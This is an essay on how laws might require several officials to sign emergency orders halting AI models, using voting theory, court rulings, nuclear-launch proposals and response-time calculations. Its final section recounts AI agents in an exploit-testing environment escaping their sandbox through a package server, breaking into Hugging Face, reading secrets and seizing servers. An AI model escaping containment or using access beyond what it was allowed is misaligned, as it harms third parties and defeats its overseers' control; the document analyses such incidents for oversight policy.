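Officials' interests may also conflict, even when they agree on the facts. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, asked which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group would decide. That person expects both external costs, which are the harms others impose by acting without the person's consent, and decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people must agree, external costs fall, reaching zero when everyone must agree, while decision costs rise. The person would choose the rule that minimises the sum of the two.

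Bargaining makes decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. If any two of three agencies can order a halt, and one demands a favour in return for its signature, the other two can go ahead without it. If all three must sign, that agency can hold out for something unrelated, such as control over future inspections of the developer. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock treat these costs as the economic reason for accepting less than unanimity. They would also count agreements that people never reach, so a halt that fails because the agencies cannot agree on terms counts as a decision cost.

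Their book also distinguishes between letting one named official act and letting anyone in a group act. They point out that putting a single commissioner in charge of road repairs costs taxpayers less than letting any resident order them. Similarly, in the example above, wrongful halts rise from 20% with one official to 48.8% when any one of three can order a halt.

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules and found behaviour consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's theory. The theory fits halts less well, because unanimity removes external costs only for people who have a vote, and neither the developer nor the public would have one. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and a developer could cite that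 argument for requiring more signatures. Someone living near a power grid that a model could disable would have an equally good reason to want fewer.

### Officials who rely on each other's signatures

The calculations so far assume that officials behave the same way under every rule, but an official who knows that two others must also sign may read the file less carefully and approve more readily. If this raised each official's chance of approving an unjustified halt from 0.2 to 0.4, an all-of-three rule would let through 6.4% of unjustified halts instead of 0.8%. If the chance rose above about 0.58, the rule would let through more of them than a single careful official would. Three signatures would still take longer to collect, even if the protection were closer to that of one real check than three. Readier approval would, however, also reduce missed halts.

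Another objection applies even when officials are careful. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, considered jurors who all want the right verdict but have each seen different evidence. When a guilty verdict must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who has seen some evidence of innocence might therefore reason that, if their vote matters, the others must all have seen evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict too. If many jurors reason like this, a unanimity rule can lead juries to convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones at high rates.

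Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, calculated predictions for nine voters whose private evidence is right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, strategic voters whose evidence points against a proposal should still support it 77% of the time. The group would then reject about 48% of good proposals and accept about 20% of bad ones, compared with about 10% of each under majority rule. If everyone followed their own evidence, a unanimous group would accept almost no bad proposals but reject 96% of good ones. Strategic voting therefore reduces a unanimous group's total errors but increases its wrongful approvals.

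This prediction depends on people voting without talking to each other. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Under fairly general conditions, jurors could then do no better than vote honestly, and unanimity outperformed every other rule. Officials deciding on a halt would be closer to Coughlan's jurors. They could confer first, as the bank agencies did when they exchanged drafts for two days in March 2023, and they could reconsider a refused halt with better evidence, much as a case can be retried after a mistrial.

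### Unanimity in the laboratory

Bouton and colleagues tested their predictions at the University of Bonn in 2012, in 48 sessions of 18 people. In each round, a computer secretly picked a blue or a red jar and showed each participant one ball from it. Groups of nine then voted, without discussion, on which jar it was, and members earned more if their group was right. Blue stood for adopting a proposal and red for keeping the status quo, so choosing red when the jar was blue corresponds to a missed halt.

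They compared three of the rules in most detail. Under unanimity, a single red vote made the group choose red. Under majority rule, the group needed five blue votes to choose blue. Under majority rule with a veto, participants could vote blue, vote red or veto blue, and the group chose blue only if blue had a majority and nobody vetoed it.

In the balanced version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the lopsided version, the blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar only 30% red, so a single red ball was strong evidence for the red jar. Each session lasted 50 rounds, and the table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25, when participants had already had time to learn.

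| Rule | Balanced evidence | Lopsided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

With balanced evidence, groups that had to be unanimous made about three times as many mistakes as the other groups. Almost all of these mistakes were failures to choose blue when they should have. Participants with a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicted. About 31% of participants always did so, and 41% never did. In simulations based on these votes, nine-member groups in which five had seen a blue ball chose blue only 4% of the time.

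*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) also found that people block more readily than the theory predicts. Mock juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. On this evidence, a legislator who requires every signature should worry much less about extra wrongful halts than about missed ones.

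The lopsided version favoured unanimity because one person could hold nearly conclusive evidence against the proposal. An official might have such evidence if a classified test had shown that a reported jailbreak did not work. Majority rule with a veto did well in both versions because it let people express mild doubt without blocking the proposal. An AI law could copy this by requiring two of three officials to approve a halt and letting any of them veto it, perhaps only with written reasons. The same reasoning supports letting one official order a halt alone on nearly conclusive evidence of danger, though the experiment did not test that.

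Bouton and colleagues also tested a fourth rule that was mathematically identical to majority with a veto, except that a red vote was the veto and "abstain" was the ordinary vote against. The new labels significantly changed the results. A halt law with a veto should therefore call an ordinary refusal "no" and give the veto a separate name, so that officials don't veto by default.

These participants earned about €13 each, had no private interest in the outcome and could not talk to one another. Cabinet officials would differ on all three points, and being able to talk would probably help unanimity most.

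### Probabilities that nobody knows

No government has ordered enough AI halts for anyone to estimate how often officials judge them correctly, so the 0.9 and 0.2 are only illustrations. The result depends heavily on these values, and extra signatures help less when each official is better at rejecting unjustified halts. If p were 0.1 and each official approved 10% of unjustified halts instead of 20%, requiring all three signatures would be better than requiring two only if a missed halt did less harm than a wrongful one. If each approved 40%, requiring all three would be better as long as a missed halt did less than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

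Voters seem to behave strategically even without exact probabilities. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) gave participants no figures for how reliable their evidence was, and still found the strategic voting seen in earlier experiments. So officials might adjust their votes to the number of signatures required even though they could not calculate the odds, and a drafter cannot assume that they will simply report what they think.

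Agencies could collect part of the missing data by giving each prospective signatory the same simulated halt proposals, some justified and some not, and recording the answers before the officials confer. This would give rough approval rates and show how often the officials make the same mistakes. It would not show how many real proposals will be justified, because that depends on how dangerous future models turn out to be and on who asks for the halts.

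## Protection against abuse and the independence of the signatories

The calculations so far treat an unjustified halt as a mistake. But an official might also order a halt knowing there is no emergency, or block one knowing there is. Requiring a second signature protects well against some of these abuses but makes others easier, and how well it protects depends on whether the signatories are independent of each other and of the President.

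### Four abuses of a halt power

An official could halt a model to punish its developer, perhaps because the company had criticised the government or turned down a contract. A second signatory who does not share the grudge can stop this by refusing to sign. The first official would also have to write a safety case for the halt that somebody in another department will read.

An official could instead halt one developer's model to help a competitor. Under a 90-day order, the developer could lose many of its customers while a rival's product stayed on sale. Such an order looks just like an honest one. A signatory who reads only the file on the halted model may not notice that another company's equally dangerous model is still running. A law could require the proposer to list comparable models and explain why the order does not cover them. Anthropic's main complaint in June 2026 was that other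 models could produce the same exploit.

The third abuse is to use the threat of a halt to extract concessions, such as a cheap government contract or a change in what a model will say about politics. A threat from one official is less frightening if a colleague must also sign. But requiring several signatures also gives each signatory a veto, which they could trade for favors. A developer facing a justified halt could offer something to whichever signatory seemed most willing to refuse, or that signatory could ask for something in return for refusing.

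A second signature also makes it easier to protect an ally by refusing a justified halt. If three officials must sign, a friendship with any one of them can protect the ally, rather than only a friendship with the one official who decides alone.

Suppose each official has a 10% chance of being willing to join a bad-faith halt, and a 10% chance of being willing to block a justified one in bad faith, independently of the others. Requiring three signatures instead of one reduces the chance that every signatory would join a bad-faith halt from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least one would block a justified halt from 10% to 27.1%. A legislator should therefore prefer three signatures if the main fear is persecution of a company, but not if it is favouritism toward one.

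No rule about signatures restrains pressure that never becomes an order, such as the request that led OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

### The argument for a second signature

The case for concurrence as a protection against abuse has five premises:

1. Sooner or later, an official with the power to halt AI will want to use it without good reason.
2. The law can deprive the order of force until somebody else signs it.
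3. That other person will recognise a bad case and be willing to refuse.
4. The refusal will hold, because whoever wants the order cannot simply replace the person who refused.
5. The abuse and error this prevents would do more harm than the justified halts it blocks.

Few people deny that officials sometimes misuse power, and Congress has for decades required a second signature for other emergency actions. Whether this protection is worth the halts it would block depends on the losses and probabilities in the previous section. The weakest claims in the argument for a second signature are that the other signatory will refuse a bad order and that the refusal will hold. Both require the signatories to be independent, so a drafter needs to ask who can dismiss each one, where each gets their evidence, and what ties each has to the AI companies.

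### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The statute allowed a President to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

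In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the restriction on the President's power to remove officials violated the separation of powers, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Ordering a company to switch off its model fits that description well.

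Congress can therefore probably no longer give a halt power to a commission and protect its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the President can now likely dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom a department head supervises and may appoint. According to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*, Slaughter said the ruling let presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs".

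The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception. Trump tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay while she challenged her removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The majority held that a President may dismiss a governor only for cause, after giving notice and a chance to answer. It based the exception on the history of the first two national banks, which influenced the currency without being under the President's control.

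The limits of the governors' protection are unsettled. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* reported that the majority wrote it "need not fully demarcate the contours of 'cause' today". A President could therefore try again with a different accusation. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) also lists as an open question how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors keep this protection.

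This makes the governors a risky choice of signatory for an AI halt, even apart from their lack of expertise. Their exception rests on monetary policy, which has nothing to do with halting a model. A developer could argue that protected officials are not allowed to sign such an order, and a President could use their new role to challenge the protection.

The ruling also weakens the financial model that an AI law might copy. Gargano (2026) writes in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* that it directly affects the FDIC's leadership. Of the three bodies that must agree to seize a failing firm, only the Federal Reserve now has members whom the Court has clearly shielded from removal. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve disagreed openly about living wills in 2016 and 2024, when FDIC directors had less reason to fear for their jobs. The two agencies may therefore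 disagree less freely today than those cases suggest, at least on a matter the President cares about.

### Three signatories whom the President can dismiss

If an AI law required the Secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense to sign every halt, their signatures would add little to the President's own decision on any halt the President cared about. The President could force a halt through by dismissing a Secretary who refused and having an acting successor sign, or block one by having a single Secretary withhold a signature.

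Signatories whom the President can dismiss would still add some protection against abuse. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his Attorney General to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. The Attorney General resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order that evening. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only hours, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency the following year. A Secretary who refuses to sign an AI halt could likewise force a President either to give way or to dismiss the Secretary publicly.

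A law could discourage a President from dismissing signatories without restricting the power to do so. It could require the President to tell Congress within a day if a signatory left office while a halt was under consideration, and to attach any written objections the signatory made. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. A duty triggered by a dismissal might be more vulnerable to challenge, since a President could call it a penalty for using a constitutional power.

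The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorums and supermajority votes for commissions. Where the President's party holds a bare majority of the seats, a supermajority rule would require at least one member from the other party to agree. But the commission might then act slowly or not at all.

This protection depends on whether the law counts serving members or seats. Under a two-thirds rule that counts only serving members, as Title II's does, a five-member board needs four votes, so two objectors can block a halt. If the President dismisses both, three members remain and two votes are enough. Trump's dismissals at the FTC similarly ended an even split between the parties. If the law counted seats instead, a halt would still need four votes. The President could not then get the required votes by dismissing objectors, but whenever two seats were empty, the board could not order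 a halt until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

### What dependence does to the figures

Independent officials who each approve 20% of unjustified halts would all approve only 0.8% of them. Now suppose that in a share c of cases the three act as one, because they defer to the same person or believe the same misleading report. In those cases they approve an unjustified halt 20% of the time, like a single official. The all-must-agree rule then wrongly halts in

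0.2 × c + 0.008 × (1 − c)

of unjustified cases. If they act as one half the time, this is 10.4%, which is 13 times the figure for independent officials. Even if they act as one in only a tenth of cases, it is 2.7%.

When officials often act together, requiring all of them to agree gives a wrongful-halt rate of 10.4%, the same as requiring agreement from two of three independent officials. It also misses about 18.6% of justified halts, compared with 2.8% under the two-of-three rule. Unanimity among officials who often act together can therefore block many justified halts without giving much of the protection against wrongful ones that unanimity among independent officials would.

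The formula assumes that officials who act as one are no more likely to approve an unjustified halt than a single official, which may be too optimistic. If the President has demanded the halt, they may approve it every time. Suppose that the President demands one in ten of the unjustified halts that officials consider, and that officials who can be dismissed always comply. Suppose also that they judge the other nine independently, each with a 20% chance of wrongly approving a halt. A single official then approves 28% of unjustified halts, and three officials approve 10.7%. Requiring three signatures prevents most honest mistakes, but the President demanded over nine-tenths of the unjustified halts that are still approved.

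Replacing one of the three signatories with someone whose judgment is no better, but whom the President cannot dismiss, cuts the total from 10.7% to 2.7%. Adding a fourth or fifth Cabinet member would hardly change it. One independent signatory therefore protects better against abuse by a President than several extra signatories the President can dismiss.

Officials who rely on the same evidence may not judge independently, even if nobody is pressuring them. In June 2026, the warning about Fable 5 passed from Amazon to one official after another, and even an honest Cabinet could have repeated the same misunderstanding. The two bank agencies were better placed in 2023 because each had its own examiners and its own contact with banks. An AI law could give each signatory the original test records and a separate team to rerun the most important tests. If there were no time to rerun them, each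 team could at least look for an innocent explanation for the results.

Ties to companies can bias signatories for or against a halt. An official may own shares in an AI developer, hope to work there, or run a department that relies on its model. A Defense Secretary whose analysts depended on a model would have a reason to refuse a halt, and one in a contract dispute with the developer would have a reason to sign. Federal criminal law bars most executive officials from handling matters that affect their own finances. That law does not cover friendship or a department's reliance on a supplier, so a halt law would need its own rule for when a signatory must hand the decision to a deputy.

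### The nuclear certification proposal

The closest debate about making a President's decision depend on subordinates concerns nuclear weapons, which the President can order the armed forces to use without anyone's agreement. Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, outlined a proposal to change this in a short article (Betts and Waxman, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, 2017) and developed it in *The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018).

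Under their proposal, the Defense Secretary would have to certify in writing that a launch order really came from the President, and the Attorney General would have to certify that it was legal. Both officials would have alternates. The rule would apply only to first use of nuclear weapons by the United States, so a President could still order a response to a nuclear attack without these certifications.

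Betts and Waxman wanted to guard against a President who orders a launch without proper thought, officers who disobey because an order seems irrational, and a false order from a hacker, a rogue aide or a technical fault. Under existing practice, a President is expected to consult advisers but does not have to. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that he would question an order he thought illegal, but when asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know.

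The constitutional objection is that the President is commander in chief and Congress may not tell a commander how to use existing weapons. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, made this objection on historical grounds. Before the Constitution, Congress could both make rules for the armed forces and direct their operations. The framers kept only the first power for Congress, which suggests that they meant the President to direct operations. Betts and Waxman replied that Congress may declare war and regulate the military, and that their rule would only ensure that commands were lawful, without removing any option. They conceded that courts would probably avoid the question and that a President might refuse to be bound. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, also argued that Congress should regulate nuclear weapons by statute.

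Others doubted that the certificates would help, or feared that they would do harm. Singh considered agreement within the executive less problematic than a ban on first use, a requirement for Congress's approval or the existing system, but pointed out that a President can fire anybody in the chain of command who obstructs a launch. Goldsmith (2026), in *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, expected little resistance from government lawyers, noting that they had accepted the White House's account of the facts when they approved military strikes on boats. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argued that added signatures would cause delay and make enemies doubt that the weapons would work when needed. She preferred training leaders and having officials consult Congress long before a crisis.

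The constitutional objection is much weaker for an AI halt. The Constitution gives the President command of the armed forces, but the power to halt a private company's model would come from Congress, which could attach conditions to it. A President might still quote *Slaughter*, in which Roberts cited Alexander Hamilton's warning against an executive "subject in whole or in part to the control and co-operation of others". But that passage concerns advisers who share the President's power. A law could also avoid most of this problem by giving the halt power to the signatories themselves.

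A missing signature would also matter more for an AI halt than for a nuclear launch. A missile officer has minutes to decide whether to disobey a President and may face a court martial for doing so. A developer would have lawyers, and could keep its model running on the ground that a halt order with one signature missing had no legal force. This would be risky, but a judge could check the signatures far more easily than assess the danger.

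Certification could also protect developers from forged orders. A developer that feared heavy daily fines might obey a fake halt order before checking it, shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on. If the second signatory had to confirm the order through a separate channel, a forger would also have to deceive that signatory or compromise that channel.

The President could dismiss an official who refuses to sign, and this weakness of the nuclear proposal applies fully to an AI halt. Betts and Waxman's best answer is that requiring a certificate gives colleagues time to object and, in an extreme case, gives the Cabinet time to begin removing an unfit President under the 25th Amendment. That is a good reason to slow down a nuclear first strike, but in an AI emergency the same hours of delay might let a dangerous model spread.

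### Signatories from outside the Cabinet

Congress could look for independence outside the Cabinet. Most of the candidates have either a legal problem or a practical one.

| Signatory | Can the President dismiss them? | Main legal obstacle | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judge | No | Judges decide legal cases, not policy | Little technical knowledge |
| Congressional leaders | No | Members of Congress may not execute the law | Party loyalty |
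| Independent commission | Very probably | None, if the President can dismiss its members | Objectors may lose their seats |
| Technical institute | Probably, at least through its department | Its head would need a valid appointment as an officer | Its department controls its budget |
| Licensed auditor | No | Private firms may not be able to hold a government veto | The developer pays it |
| Vice President | No | No clear one | Shares the President's political fortunes |

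Similar proposals for nuclear weapons have included some of the same officials. The Arms Control Association described one that would require the President, the Vice President and the Speaker of the House to agree, and called the idea of involving the Supreme Court "ludicrous".

Congressional leaders face the clearest legal barrier to serving as signatories. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn the Attorney General's decision to allow an immigrant to stay in the country. Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President. In 1991, the Court rejected a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. The Speaker therefore almost certainly could not be a required signatory for an AI halt. Congress could still require the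 executive to notify its leaders, and it could pass a bill to end a halt, though the President could veto it.

A judge offers the most independence. Judges keep their posts for life and already approve search warrants at short notice, after hearing only the government's side. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. It concludes that if companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would run through the courts, so a judge may have to be involved anyway. The judge should decide a legal question, such as whether the evidence reasonably supports the finding of danger, and not whether a halt is wise. If the question is too narrow, the judge becomes the rubber stamp that Merrill complained of in Title II. Because a judge cannot start a case, requiring a judge's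 signature can prevent a wrongful halt but does not help when an official refuses to propose a justified one.

The staff of a technical institute could tell whether a jailbreak was serious, but they would work for a department head whom the President can dismiss. The institute might be more useful supplying facts than holding a veto. The law could require it to send its test results to every signatory and to the judge at the same time, so that a Secretary could overrule its opinion but not hide it.

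Licensed auditors would be a poor choice to hold a veto over halts, even though they would know the developer's systems best. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their assessors, so an assessor would please its client by refusing to approve a halt. Courts have also been suspicious, since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), of laws that give private companies power over other companies. An auditor's warning is more credible than its reassurance because a warning goes against its financial interest. The bill would require auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk, which makes better use of them than requiring their signature for a halt.

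The Vice President could be one of the signatories. Jonas and McWhorter would require the President, the Vice President and the Defense Secretary to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. The Vice President is the only senior member of the executive whom the President did not appoint and cannot dismiss. But the President and Vice President ran for election together and usually share donors and allies, and the federal conflict-of-interest statute exempts them both. A Vice President would therefore be a reasonable check on a President's sudden impulse, but a poor check on favouritism toward a company that supports them both.

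On balance, a judge is the best protection against a wrongful halt, if the law requires both the judge's signature and evidence from a technical institute. Neither the signature nor the evidence helps much if officials refuse to act. To address that problem, the law would need to let more than one official propose a halt.

### Who answers for a shared decision

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. A concurrence rule addresses only the first question. If the trigger is vague, three officials have the same excessive discretion as one, and they may find it easier to stretch a definition if they all agree to do so. For example, adding signatories would not narrow the AI Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control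 trigger.

Colgan and colleagues had nearly the opposite complaint, that proposals focus too much on who decides and too little on carrying out the decision. Officials might not be able to find the hardware an AI system runs on, and data centres have kept operating on backup power after losing their grid connection. The two criticisms are compatible, because a well-drafted list of signatories does little good if the order is too vague to obey or nobody can enforce it.

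The oldest objection to shared decisions is that they make it unclear who is responsible. Hamilton argued in 1788 that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and Roberts relied on the passage in *Slaughter*. Voters know whom to blame when one President is in charge, but if three Secretaries signed a halt that turned out to be baseless, each could claim to have trusted the other two.

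This is a fair criticism of unexplained signatures, but responsibility can also be unclear when only one official signs. Lutnick alone signed the letter of June 2026, and outsiders still cannot tell which of the officials involved was most responsible for it. A rule requiring each signatory to state in writing the evidence they relied on and any doubts they had would have left a clearer record. Betts and Waxman's division of labour would also help, because an official who certifies one specific point cannot easily blame a colleague if that point is wrong.

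Refusals should also be put in writing, since a blocked halt may otherwise leave no record. The law could require any signatory who refuses a halt to send reasons to the relevant committees of Congress within a few days, in secret if necessary. This would discourage officials from refusing in order to protect an ally, but it could also make them too willing to sign, because refusing a necessary halt may lead to an inquiry into many deaths, while approving an unnecessary one may anger investors. Public opinion could add to the pressure to sign. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. A law that records refusals should therefore record approvals just as fully, so that officials expect to defend either decision.

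## The delay that required agreement adds in a fast crisis

Each extra signature takes time to collect, even when every signatory is honest and willing to sign. How much this delay matters depends on how long the other steps needed to stop the model take.

### Six stages between a danger and a halt

An emergency halt has six stages:

- detection, when somebody notices what the model is doing or could do;
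- reporting, when the news reaches an official who can act on it;
- assessment, when staff work out how serious the danger is;
- agreement, when the required signatories answer;
- service, when the order reaches the developer;
- compliance, when the developer stops the model.

A concurrence rule directly lengthens only the agreement stage. It may also lengthen the assessment stage if each signatory's staff repeat the important tests before advising them to sign. The other four stages take as long with one signatory as with three.

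Reporting an incident and carrying out a halt can both be slow. In June 2026, Anthropic needed more than four and a half hours after Lutnick's letter arrived to switch off two models, and it only had to cut off access to them. Reporting can legally take days. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines that several jurisdictions set for developers. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Cutting a 72-hour deadline to 24 hours could save up to two days, probably far more than a legislator could save by requiring fewer officials to agree.

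### How long it takes to collect signatures

Suppose officials answer independently and their response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. An official who has not yet answered is then equally likely to answer in the next hour, however long the wait has been. Half of all answers arrive within 2.8 hours, but one in twenty takes more than 12. Suppose also, for now, that every official eventually signs.

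If staff approach three officials in turn, the three waits add up to 12 hours on average. If they approach all three at once, the first answer arrives after 1.3 hours on average, because any of the three can supply it. The second takes another 2 hours, with two officials left to answer, and the third takes another 4. The total is 7.3 hours, more than half of it spent waiting for the slowest official. A two-of-three rule doesn't require the third answer, so it takes only 3.3 hours, less than the 4 hours for one named official.

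In general, if n officials each take m hours on average and k of them must sign, the average wait is

m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

An order is useful only if it arrives while there is still something to prevent. Suppose the chance to act closes after a random time, also exponential, with an average of w hours. While i officials have yet to answer, the probability that one of them does so before the chance closes is

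i × w / (i × w + m).

With w = 24 and m = 4, the chance that the next official signs in time is 18/19 when three have yet to answer, 12/13 when two have and 6/7 when only one has. Multiplying the three gives a 75.0% chance that all three sign in time. A two-of-three rule needs only the first two signatures, so the chance rises to 87.4%.

| Rule | Average wait | Wait exceeds 12 hours | Order is in time |
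|---|---|---|---|
| One named official | 4 hours | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| All of three, asked in turn | 12 hours | 42.3% | 63.0% |
| All of three, asked together | 7.3 hours | 14.2% | 75.0% |
| Any two of three | 3.3 hours | 0.7% | 87.4% |
| Any three of five | 3.1 hours | 0.1% | 88.0% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree can be faster than relying on one named official, because two can still issue the order when the third is unreachable, for example on a plane. The difference is largest for very long waits, which are the most likely to cause a missed halt. A wait of more than 12 hours is about seven times as likely with one official as with two of three.

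The two-of-three rule beats a single official only if the average time available (w) is longer than an official's average response time (m). If both are four hours, the two rules each succeed half the time, while requiring all three officials to agree succeeds only a quarter of the time. If w is shorter than m, a single official is better but would still usually be too late.

Refusals widen the gap between the rules. If each official refuses one justified halt in ten, as in the earlier error-rate example, and a refusal is final, a single official approves 77.1% of justified halts in time. The figure is 83.0% when two of three officials must agree and 54.6% when all three must.

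A legislator who insists on unanimity can recover most of the lost time by naming deputies. If each of the three signatories has an equally quick deputy, the first of each pair to answer can decide. When everyone signs, this cuts the average wait from 7.3 hours to 3.7, and the order is in time in 86.2% of cases, slightly more than with one official who has no deputy. However, someone who wants the halt may approach whichever of the two seems more compliant. A law could reduce this risk by requiring staff to contact both at the same time.

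These figures assume that officials are slow for unrelated reasons. In practice they may all be waiting for the same laboratory to finish the same test, and then spare signatories help little. Suppose the officials spend three of the four hours waiting for the same evidence, and each then takes one more hour on average to decide. Getting one official's approval still takes 4 hours on average, while two of three take 3.8 and all three take 4.8. Requiring all three now adds 50 minutes compared with a single official, instead of the more than three hours it adds when their delays are unrelated. The March 2023 bank rescue looks more like the case with a shared wait, since the formal approvals took one afternoon of a 54-hour weekend.

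### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The incident that Lieu and Moran cited when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act shows how long each stage can take. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they escaped through a package server, an internal service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

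OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of most of the events below. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions by the agents and gives the time of the last one. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction at length. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity at around this time. |
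| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff investigate and advise that the test does not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package server, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents confidential data. |
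| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents take their last recorded action at Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
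| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version that it had missed. |

More than eight days passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's data and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Hugging Face was much quicker, and the agents' last action came about 58 hours after that theft, once its staff had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings earlier, but nobody had connected them or given them enough priority. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face promised in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

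Even after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, the government could not have halted the right model, because until 20 July nobody could have identified which company to order. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but said that nobody yet knew which model it used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

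Requiring more officials to agree would have added little time compared with these delays. Under the assumptions above, asking three officials instead of one adds 3.3 hours, less than 2% of the eight days that OpenAI took to detect the attack.

A delay of a few hours can still allow harm after somebody has detected a problem. OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July to stop the first tests. In that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's cloud services and took full control of a server. Carrying out the halt was also slow, although the company wanted to stop. Responders blocked ExploitGym and cut network access on 20 July, but shutting down the model family took until 23 July, and the last version ran until 29 July, ten days after the alert. Even if a government signed an order within minutes, it might wait days for a complete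 halt.

The most useful missed opportunity came on 27 June, two weeks before the theft, when on-call staff linked the alert to the ExploitGym test and decided to let the test continue. They could have recommended stopping it without anyone else's agreement, so this was an error of assessment, which one signatory can make as easily as three. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may decide to pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

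### What officials did after the disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. By then Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the attack only after somebody had notified the FBI.

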